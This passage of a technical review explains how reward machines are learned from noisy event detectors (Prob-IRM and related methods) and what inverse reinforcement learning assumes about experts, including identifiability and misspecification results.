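Coffee is so rare that about a third of the detector's reports of it are false alarms, even though the detector is 99% accurate. If the detector reports nothing, the probability of coffee is about 0.0002.

### Learning from uncertain traces

ILASP, the logic-learning program that ISA uses, requires definite labels. Prob-IRM therefore draws ten random versions of each trace. In each version, every event is included at each step with its estimated probability. Suppose that in a successful trace, coffee has probability 0.9 at one step, the office has probability 0.9 at a later step, and all other probabilities are negligible. On average, 81% of the versions are {coffee}, {office}, 9% contain only coffee, 9% contain only the office, and 1% are empty. All of them count as examples of success, but the correct one is by far the most common.

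Prob-IRM merges identical samples into one example and gives it a weight proportional to

(k + 0.25m) / n

where k is the number of copies from the agent's own traces, m is the number of copies generated from the current machine, and n is the number of examples with the same outcome. Dividing by n keeps rare successes from being swamped by failures. Without this step, the first machines learned for the Coffee task captured only the rule about avoiding decorations, because a random agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee.

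ILASP then looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = size of the machine + total weight of the examples it gets wrong

Suppose each transition adds 2 to a machine's size and each condition adds 1. A machine that accepts every office visit has one transition and one condition, so its size is 3. If it wrongly accepts walks without coffee that have a total weight of 300, its score is 303. A machine that requires coffee first has a size of 6. It wrongly rejects successful samples with a missing coffee label, and if these have a total weight of 90, its score is 96. ILASP chooses the second machine because its score is lower, and treats those samples as noise.

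ISA adds a state only when no smaller machine fits all the examples. This rule doesn't work for a learner that may ignore examples, because it can always return a machine that is too small. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start and relies on the score to keep the machine simple.

The balance depends on the total weight of all examples, which Parac and colleagues set to 3,200. With totals of 100 or 200, the machines were too simple to reliably solve a task with both coffee and mail.

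### Keeping track of an uncertain machine state

If the agent isn't sure it has picked up coffee, it can't be sure of the machine state either. Prob-IRM keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state u and updates it after every step:

b′(u′) = Σ P(ℓ) · b(u)

The sum runs over all pairs of a state u and a label ℓ that lead to u′. The method assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, so the probability P(ℓ) of a label is the product of the probabilities that each event is present or absent, as ℓ specifies.

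In the paper's example, the agent moves left from (4,6) to the coffee machine at (3,6), and the detector reports coffee. The probability of coffee is 0.6513 and that of the office is 0.0001. Before this step, the agent was almost certain that it had no coffee. The probability that it still has none is 0.9998 × (1 − 0.6513) = 0.3486. The full update is:

| Machine state | Before the step | After the step |
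|---|---|---|
| no coffee | 0.9998 | 0.3486 |
| has coffee | 0.0002 | 0.6513 |
| success | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| failure | 0 | 0 |

The policy is a neural network that receives the agent's observation and these probabilities. Parac and colleagues train it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its reward at each step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. If the probability of success rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and the probability of failure stays the same, the reward is 0.6. The agent also gets shaping rewards for likely progress through the machine. All these rewards come from the learned machine, so if the machine is wrong, the policy is trained towards the wrong goal until the agent replaces the machine.

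### Deciding when to learn a new machine

A single surprising episode may result from a detector error, so Prob-IRM doesn't treat it as a counterexample. It calculates the cross-entropy error of each episode, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the final belief assigns to the actual outcome. If the agent succeeded, for example, the error is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2.

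The agent learns a new machine when the average error since the last attempt exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical p of about 0.55. It waits for a minimum number of episodes first, and it keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better. Because of this last check, performance hardly changed in tests with thresholds from 0 to 2.

### The Prob-IRM experiments

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with agents that used a handwritten machine, and with recurrent PPO, which uses an LSTM's memory instead of a machine. The office tasks were delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting A, B, C and D in order. They averaged the results over five sets of ten random maps.

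The other environment, WaterWorld, is continuous. The agent is a ball that drifts among twelve moving balls of six colours and has to touch certain colours in the right order. One task is to touch red, then green, then blue, and another adds cyan at the end. In a third, the agent must touch green after red but may touch blue at any time.

The researchers tested "sensor confidence" levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that a reported event really happened. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event made mistakes, except in the task with mail, where both the coffee and mail detectors did.

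| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | matched the handwritten machine at all levels, but learned more slowly | good without noise, much worse with it | never succeeded consistently |
| Coffee and mail | comparable to the handwritten machine at all levels | good without noise, much worse with it | failed |
| A, B, C, D | succeeded at 1.0 and 0.9, declined at 0.8 | good without noise, did not converge with it | failed |
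| Red, green, blue | close to the handwritten machine at all levels | good without noise, much worse with it | much slower |
| Green after red, blue at any time | matched the handwritten machine at all levels | worse with noise | slower, but succeeded |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeded at all levels | failed even without noise | no progress |

This is strong evidence that a learner has to allow for noise, but the last row overstates the difference. ISA normally checks for counterexamples as it goes along. Here it received all the conflicting examples from a batch of episodes at once, and ILASP ran out of time.

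The noise was also milder than a confidence of 0.8 might suggest. For an event as rare as coffee in the example above, a detector needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% to reach that confidence. It would still give a false alarm about every 200 steps, and coffee episodes could last up to 500 steps.

Two further tests on the Coffee task used more widespread noise. When the detectors for coffee, the office and decorations all made mistakes, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine lets the agent succeed in one step if coffee and the office are in the same cell, so a little probability moves to "success" at every step. An episode ends once the total probability of the terminal states reaches 0.5, and this probability built up more slowly in the learned machine.

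In the other test, the detectors were simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 score, which penalizes both missed events and false alarms, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handwritten machine, but neither performed well. This test is probably the better guide to how the method would work with real detectors. The result suggests that a good reward machine can't fully make up for poor labels.

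Prob-IRM also performs worse on long tasks. With a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to decline at four places and dropped sharply at five. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of error-free successful traces. If each required event has an 80% chance of being right, all the events are right in about 51% of samples when there are three events and 33% when there are five. False alarms reduce these figures further.

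Inference can also take up much of the running time. In the Coffee task, ILASP took less than 0.01% of it. When the agent had to visit four places, ILASP took 27% on average and 75% in the worst case at a confidence of 0.8, but under 2% on average at a confidence of 0.9.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Prob-IRM's belief update treats every label as new evidence. Suppose the agent in the earlier example keeps walking into a wall, so it stays at the coffee machine and the detector keeps reporting coffee. The probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent has only looked at the same cell three times.

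The value of a second look depends on why the detector makes mistakes. If its errors were independent between looks, two reports from the same cell would justify a probability of about 0.995. If the same stain on the floor fooled it each time, the probability should stay at 0.65. The update gives 0.88 in both cases. Parac and colleagues say this had little practical effect in their experiments.

Detector mistakes can have serious effects even when an agent already has the correct reward machine. Li and colleagues studied such agents with uncertain labels. In their mining task, the agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. If a cell has a 0.3 probability of containing gold, digging there twice raises the calculated probability of having gold to 0.51, and digging k times raises it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, so the agent learned to dig in the same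 place repeatedly.

They compared three ways of estimating the machine state:

- The "naive" method picks the most likely label at each step and moves the machine accordingly. In a driving task, the agent learned to reverse through red lights, because its camera faced forwards and couldn't see the light.
- Independent belief updating is the method that Prob-IRM later adopted. In a cleaning task, the agent often stayed in the entrance hall, where the calculated probability that the kitchen was already clean kept rising.
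- Temporal dependency modelling trains a neural network to estimate the machine state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated looks at the same thing add little.

In all four test environments, the third method did about as well as an agent with perfect labels. A recurrent PPO agent without the machine made little progress. But the estimator needed training data with the correct machine states, taken from 2,000 episodes in each of the three larger environments. Producing that data requires the machine and perfect labels for those episodes, so the method can't directly replace Prob-IRM's update when the machine is unknown.

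### Relearning without end

Prob-IRM also lacks ISA's convergence guarantee, because its learner can ignore examples. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. The examples have a total weight of 10, and adding a transition carries a penalty of 6. If A and B have each occurred once, each example weighs 5, so ignoring B carries a smaller penalty than adding a transition for it. Once B has occurred twice, it weighs about 7 and A weighs about 3, so the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B. More visits to A then make it switch back, and this can go on for ever even with perfect labels.

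The switches become rarer because changing the proportions takes more and more episodes. By the hundredth machine, the agent would need about 500 million new traces to trigger the next switch. Giving every example infinite weight would restore the guarantee, but the learner would then have to fit every detector error again.

### Correcting the labels while learning

Verginis and colleagues try to correct the labels themselves. Their algorithm extends JIRP and keeps a probability for each event in each cell. If the current probability is b and the detector reports the event, the new probability is

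b′ = b · p₁ / (b · p₁ + (1 − b) · p₀)

where p₁ is the chance of a report if the event is present and p₀ is the chance if it is absent. With b = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.1, one report raises the probability to 0.9 and a second raises it to 0.99. If the detector then reports nothing, the probability falls back to 0.9. In Prob-IRM's update for the Coffee task, by contrast, a later look without a report never returns the agent to "no coffee".

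The agent labels an event as present if its probability is at least 0.5, and learns the machine from these corrected labels. When the probabilities have changed enough, it discards the machine, the Q-functions and all the counterexamples, because they are based on outdated labels. Verginis and colleagues proved that the agent converges to an optimal policy if the episodes meet JIRP's length requirement and the corrected labels are right in every cell after some finite number of episodes.

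The detector doesn't have to be accurate as long as the agent knows its error rates. In an office task, the algorithm learned as quickly with a detector that was always wrong as with one that was always right, because the agent could reverse the detector's reports. But a detector that reports an event equally often whether or not it is present gives no information.

In 75 floor plans of real houses, the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. Across four detector models, the median run took between 40,000 and 49,000 steps. When the agent started with random labels and never corrected them, the median was 190,000 steps, excluding 12 floor plans in which inference took too long. On a harder task, the agent without corrections never found a reward machine.

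Ordinary Q-learning and a deep Q-network failed on the office task, but both also used random labels without correcting them. Their failure therefore doesn't show that a reward machine is better than other kinds of memory.

The method suits environments with a limited number of cells where events stay in place, which rules out WaterWorld's moving balls. It also relies on repeated observations to correct mistakes, so an unknown error that recurs on every visit to a cell would remain. Inference became impractically slow for machines with more than seven states.

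### Finding the events automatically

All these methods start with a list of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* does without one by putting conditions directly on the environment's variables. A transition that would otherwise depend on the label "coffee" might instead require the agent's horizontal position x to satisfy 2 ≤ x < 3, with a similar range for its vertical position.

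The learning algorithm, LSRM, uses JIRP's loop with an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles numerical variables. A person provides either the possible conditions or only a template, such as "x is between two numbers", in which case the solver finds the numbers as well as the machine. When a person provides the conditions, LSRM converges to a machine with the right rewards if those conditions are sufficient and the agent keeps observing every possible sequence of states. Its neural-network version isn't guaranteed to learn an optimal policy.

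This works well if position determines the reward and the agent knows its coordinates. A camera image doesn't contain those coordinates, and setting a range of brightness for each pixel would be a poor way to define a coffee machine.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats both the machine and the labelling function as unknown. It assigns one event to each of a finite set of environment states, so finding the labelling function means sorting the states into groups. Parac and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Umili and colleagues that learns the labelling function by interacting with the environment. They say a key next step is to combine this with learning reward machines from noisy traces.

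Language and vision models can also detect events and produce reward machines. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o, without special training, detected the events in their driving task nearly as well as a custom detector. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to produce reward machines automatically, as RM-VLM does. Both systems derive the machine from the model's general knowledge, not from the rewards the agent has received.

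People still have to supply a good deal:

| Method | What the agent learns besides its policy | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM (Parac and colleagues) | the machine | event names, detectors with known error rates, the outcome of each episode |
| Verginis and colleagues | the machine, and where each event occurs | event names, detectors with known error rates |
| Temporal dependency modelling (Li and colleagues) | how to estimate the machine state | the machine, event names, correct machine states for training |
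| LSRM with templates (*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*) | the machine and the numerical limits in its conditions | environment variables, a template, the number of conditions per machine state |

If people leave out an event that the reward depends on, the result can look just like detector noise, because traces with the same labels end in different outcomes. JIRP would fail to find a machine that fits these traces, which at least shows that something is wrong. Prob-IRM could treat the less common outcome as noise and learn a machine that ignores part of the task.

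## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the expert?

An agent that explores can test its hypothesised reward machine against the rewards it receives. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner sees only an expert's demonstrations and has to infer the expert's reward function from them. To do this, it needs a model of how the expert turns a reward function into behaviour, and the reward function it infers depends heavily on that model.

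### Optimal experts

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the expert makes no mistakes. The learner knows the environment's states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor γ, as well as the expert's whole policy π. It has to find a reward function R that makes π optimal. In the basic version, the reward depends only on the state, so R is a vector with one number per state.

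Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert follows π, and P_a the matrix for always taking action a. Ng and Russell showed that π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under π. It equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, the reward now plus the discounted rewards expected later. Multiplying it by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if the expert acts as usual, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same thing if the expert takes action a once and then returns to π. So the inequality means that the expert can never gain from a single deviation.

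Suppose an environment has two cells, left and right, and the expert can stay or move. The expert always goes to the right cell and stays there. The inequality then reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left). Rewards of 0 on the left and 1 on the right satisfy it, as do 5 and 100, or 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward that maximizes the total margin by which the expert's action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty for large rewards. A linear program can find this reward efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the method assigns −1 to the left cell and 1 to the right, although nothing the expert did shows that the left cell has a negative reward.

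Margin methods also work badly when the expert makes mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these methods require the demonstration to be clearly better than every alternative, but real demonstrations are noisy and reflect things missing from the learner's description of the environment. There may be no reward that makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

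### Noisy experts

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that the expert usually does well but sometimes doesn't. In a deterministic environment, the probability that the expert takes a particular path is

P(path) = e^(reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. If a driver loses 1 unit of reward per minute and can choose between a 10-minute route and a 12-minute one, the faster route is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, so the driver takes it 88% of the time.

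The name "maximum entropy" comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. They described each path by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looked for a distribution over paths with the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. To fit the model, the learner adjusts the reward for each feature until the average amount of that feature in its predicted paths matches the average in the expert's.

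"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its noisy model of the expert on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, its predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route. This is good evidence that the noisy model predicts drivers better, but the test couldn't check whether the inferred costs were the ones the drivers cared about, since nobody knew those.

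The 2008 model is only an approximation when actions have random results. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random results properly. It assumes the expert maximises the expected return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

The Bayesian version keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, which can express a belief such as "most states have a reward close to zero". They assume that the expert chooses each action with probability

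P(a | s, R) ∝ e^(βQ*(s, a))

where Q*(s, a) is the optimal Q-value under the reward R, and β measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. Researchers call such an expert "Boltzmann-rational". At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to being optimal. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each R by the probability of all the observed actions under R, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

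Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner can minimize its expected loss by following the optimal policy for the average reward function. In their simulations, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, both when the expert hadn't finished learning and when it planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

The two noisy models can assign different probabilities to the same expert's choices. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. If the noise applies to whole paths, each route has probability one third. If it applies to each action, the expert first picks between two equally good roads, so the separate route has probability one half and the other two have one quarter each. A learner that assumes the wrong model would infer a preference the expert doesn't have.

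### How one choice can point either way

The effect of these assumptions is easiest to see with a single choice. Suppose an expert can use drinks machine A or drinks machine B, and picks A 88% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the difference in value between the two is

Q(A) − Q(B) = (1/β) · ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (1/β) · ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2/β

If β is 1, A is worth about 2 more than B. If β is 4, the same behaviour implies a gap of only 0.5, because such a reliable expert would choose A almost every time if the gap were 2.

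A wrong β scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option ranks higher or how the inferred rewards trade off against each other. The error matters when someone combines the inferred reward with one from another source. For example, if a robot loses 0.1 reward for every minute of walking, it will walk up to 20 minutes further for A if the inferred reward gap is 2, but only up to 5 minutes further if the gap is 0.5.

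Now suppose that A dispenses tea and B dispenses coffee, but someone has swapped the signs. The expert values coffee at 2 more than tea, but fetches drinks for other people and so never learns of the mix-up. With β = 1, the expert again goes to A 88% of the time. A learner that knows what the machines contain, and assumes that the expert knows too, gets the size of the preference right but wrongly concludes that the expert prefers tea.

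More data makes this worse. Each visit to A multiplies the odds that tea is better by about 7.4, and each visit to B divides them by the same number. After 100 visits, 88 of them to A, the odds favour the wrong answer by about 10⁶⁶ to 1. A learner that knew about the signs would reach the right answer from the same 100 visits.

### The assumptions

The drinks machines break two of the assumptions behind standard IRL. Here is the full list, with what goes wrong when each one fails.

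Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is optimal, or errs in a way that the learner has modelled. Random errors cancel out over many demonstrations, but the learner can't tell a consistent bias from a preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention two biases that most models leave out. People discount hyperbolically, which makes them impatient about the near future and patient about the distant one, and they are often sensitive to risk. A learner that ignores risk aversion may conclude that someone who turns down a good bet doesn't want the prize.

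Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert knows the environment. If the expert has a false belief about it, the learner wrongly attributes the resulting behavior to the reward, as with the swapped signs. The expert must also have finished learning. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly rule out an expert who takes random actions to explore, because an exploratory visit to a place would count as evidence that the place is rewarding.

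Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert's goal stays the same. Ramachandran and Amir assume the expert follows a policy that doesn't change over time or depend on earlier events. If the expert wants coffee in the morning and lunch at noon, a learner that pools the demonstrations will infer a compromise between the two goals that the expert never pursued.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, or can simulate it. Suppose the expert walks around an icy patch to avoid slipping. A learner that thinks the floor is dry has to explain the detour some other way, for instance by a reward for visiting the cells along it. If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can estimate them from the demonstrations, but only for actions the expert sometimes takes.

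Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert and the learner have access to the same state. A nurse may change a treatment because a patient looks pale. If the records contain only blood pressure and heart rate, the data contain different treatments for what appears to be the same state, and the learner attributes the difference to noise or to the wrong measurement. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about this problem.

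Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the learner knows the expert's discount factor, γ. Suppose the expert passes up a small reward for a large one that takes three more steps to reach. If γ is 0.9, the large reward must be at least 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.4 times the small one. If the learner uses 0.5 instead, it will infer a ratio of at least 8. If the true ratio is 2, the expert would accept up to six extra steps for the large reward, but a robot using the inferred ratio of 8 and the correct γ would accept up to 19.

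Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the expert's reward is Markovian. The reward in the Coffee task isn't, so a learner that looks only at the expert's cell will conclude that going left and going down from (4,6) are equally good, whether or not the expert has coffee. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no reward function can express some tasks, and note that IRL avoids this difficulty by assuming that the expert maximises one.

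Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the demonstrations cover enough situations. An expert who always takes the direct route through a building reveals little about the rest of it. Theoretical work often assumes that the learner knows the expert's entire policy or sees every state infinitely often. *Offline Inverse RL*, which studies learning from a fixed dataset, calls the usual learning target unrealistic unless the data cover the full space.

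### Why a perfect expert leaves the reward open

Even if all these assumptions hold, the learner usually can't recover the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters.

Different reward functions can express the same preferences. Adding a constant to the reward in every state, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. The learner has to exclude it by assuming that the expert prefers some outcomes to others.

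Other rewards differ in substance but produce the same behaviour in the environment at hand. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to cell x. Cell x may be the only rewarding cell, or cell y may also carry a smaller reward, with the agent passing through y whenever that adds no steps. Both rewards fit every move, but they would lead to different behaviour if a new wall made x hard to reach and left y nearby.

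A noisy expert reveals more, because the frequencies of its actions show how much better or worse each action is than the others. If the learner knows β, it can also rule out constant rewards, which would make the expert act at random. But it still cannot tell whether the expert's reward includes potential shaping. This shaping uses numbers attached to states of the environment, whereas the shaping described earlier used numbers attached to machine states to give the agent intermediate rewards.

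Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open for an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π the expert's best policy and v its value function. So the learner can choose v freely and still explain the behaviour perfectly. In an office with 108 cells and four actions, there are 432 rewards to find. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per cell, or 324 numbers, so 108 remain free.

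Different rewards can produce the same expert behavior, which is harmless as long as the environment doesn't change. For example, suppose going left at a fork leads to a room with coffee and going right leads to an empty room. Picking up the coffee earns 1, and γ is 0.9. The expert would behave the same way if going left earned 0.9 and the coffee earned nothing, because both rewards make going left worth 0.9. But if someone moves the coffee to the room on the right, an agent with the first reward turns right, while an agent with the second still turns left.

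*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to such a potential. It describes two conventions that make the answer unique, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Econometricians commonly set the reward of one action, such as "do nothing", to zero in every state. This determines v, but the resulting reward is the true one only if doing nothing really has the same reward in every state.

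### Watching the expert in several environments

Observing the expert in a second environment can rule out rewards that explain its behavior in the first. If someone moves the coffee and the expert then turns right, the learner can reject the reward for going left.

Amin and Singh showed how few environments are enough if the learner can design them. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. It arranges the states in pairs, so that the expert can either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The expert's choice shows which of the two is more rewarding. Half of the candidates for the best state drop out in each environment, and the same procedure finds the worst state.
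2. In every other state, it offers the expert a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. It adjusts the odds until it has found the point where the expert is indifferent. If that happens at a 30% chance of the worst state, the reward lies 70% of the way from worst to best.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 108 states, about 24 environments would place every reward within a thousandth of the full range. However, the learner must be able to connect any cell to any other, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. For more ordinary cases, such as when an experimenter can only build walls in a maze, they give a method that repeatedly picks the environment expected to rule out the most rewards.

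Cao and colleagues proved that, if the expert is noisy in the assumed way, observing it in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The expert must pursue the same reward in both, and the environments must have sufficiently different transition probabilities or different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues gave a computable test for whether the environments differ enough. They combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into a matrix with two columns per state. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the office's 108 states, the matrix has 216 columns and must have rank 215.

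Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. This case is common. An expert who loves sunshine behaves just like one who is indifferent to it, since neither can change the weather. But a learner may not need the complete reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts also produces an optimal policy in a third environment.

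All of these remedies assume that the experts share one reward and that the learner has the right model of how they pursue it.

### How wrong can the model of the expert be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in a learner's model of the expert still allow it to infer a usable reward. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly under its model. They then check whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

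| Model of the expert | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus for randomness |

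The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates frequent mistakes. If an expert picks the better drinks machine 60% of the time, for whatever reason, the learner will still identify the expert's favourite correctly. The model does not allow for the expert with the swapped signs, who chooses the worse option most often.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to γ surprising, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. But the result requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and they expected a small error in γ to do only limited damage.

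Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between rewards instead of requiring an exact match. It still concludes that very mild mistakes in the expert model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This could happen with a very noisy expert, for example. If β is 0.01, an expert with a preference of 4 for A over B picks A only 51% of the time, so a habit that shifts two choices in a hundred towards B would reverse the inferred preference.

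A more accurate model of the expert can still help. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. According to the theory, however, a nearly correct model does not always give a nearly correct reward.

An incorrect reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is good enough for imitating the expert in the same environment, but not for finding out what the expert wants or doing better than the expert.

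### Learning the expert's mistakes as well

The obvious next step is to infer the expert's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward R and a "planner" p, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees only the policy p(R). For someone who always fetches coffee, all of the following pairs fit:

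- a rational planner, with a reward for delivering coffee
- a planner that always does the worst possible thing, with a penalty for delivering coffee
- a planner that ignores rewards and just walks this route, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward for each move that the person in fact makes

Any reward can explain a person's behavior if it is paired with the right planner, so the behavior alone can't rule out any reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because someone who loves coffee and always chooses what they like most acts the same in every environment as someone who hates coffee and always chooses what they like least.

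Choosing the simplest explanation works for reward machines, because a machine that is too small cannot reproduce the observed rewards, but it does not reliably identify the sensible explanation of an expert's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The planner that ignores rewards needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a human being needs much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, so it is probably longer than these useless explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and state it as a conjecture.

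"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the learner needs "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and the learner can't get them from watching people. People evidently make some of these assumptions, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

### Are modest assumptions enough?

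Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". It applies to a learner that knows nothing about the planner, and they hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let a learner infer the expert's reward. Shah and colleagues made an early attempt in 2019 to learn the expert model from data in a separate step, but according to Skalse and Abate, it ran into significant practical difficulties.

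The impossibility results still hold, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have looked for assumptions weak enough to be believable but strong enough to give guarantees. The most encouraging example is *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It allows an expert who isn't optimal for the true reward, provided that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment considered. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from error due to limited data. The guarantee covers a wrong β, which amounts to a rescaled reward, and the resulting loss grows only with the square of the mismatch. It doesn't cover the swapped signs, because no single reward fits an expert who acts as if tea were better at those two machines and coffee were better everywhere else.

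That inconsistency can reveal the learner's mistake, which behaviour in a single environment can't do. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that any behaviour in which every action has some positive probability fits the noisy model perfectly for some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward implied by a wrong model is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. If two environments are sufficiently different, there may be no reward that fits the behaviour in both, which shows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. This test would still miss an expert who consistently acts against its own reward.

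Unknown noise is a problem even in the simplest setting. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example with one state and one decision. Suppose an expert picks A 90% of the time and B 10%. The expert might always want A but have their choice replaced by a coin toss a fifth of the time, or they might deliberately pick B one time in ten. The data are identical, so to tell the two apart, the learner needs to know the amount of noise or get another kind of feedback.

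Another response is to find all the rewards compatible with the demonstrations and the assumptions, instead of a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with this set, called the feasible set. If the set is large, the user at least knows that the demonstrations do little to narrow down the reward.

People can also supply other kinds of data, such as which of two recorded paths they prefer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) combines such comparisons from several experts, some of whom may be careless or systematically report the opposite of the truth. It estimates the reward together with a trust value for each expert. This value is positive for a reliable expert, zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one whose answers should be reversed. If the experts' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the reward up to its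 scale and a constant, and the trust values up to a matching scale.

This is much more than demonstrations alone can give when the experts' biases are unknown. But the predictions depend only on each trust value multiplied by a difference in reward, so reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. The comparisons therefore show which experts agree with each other, but someone still has to tell the learner which group is truthful.

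## Can a reward machine be learned from demonstrations, and what is lost without the rewards?

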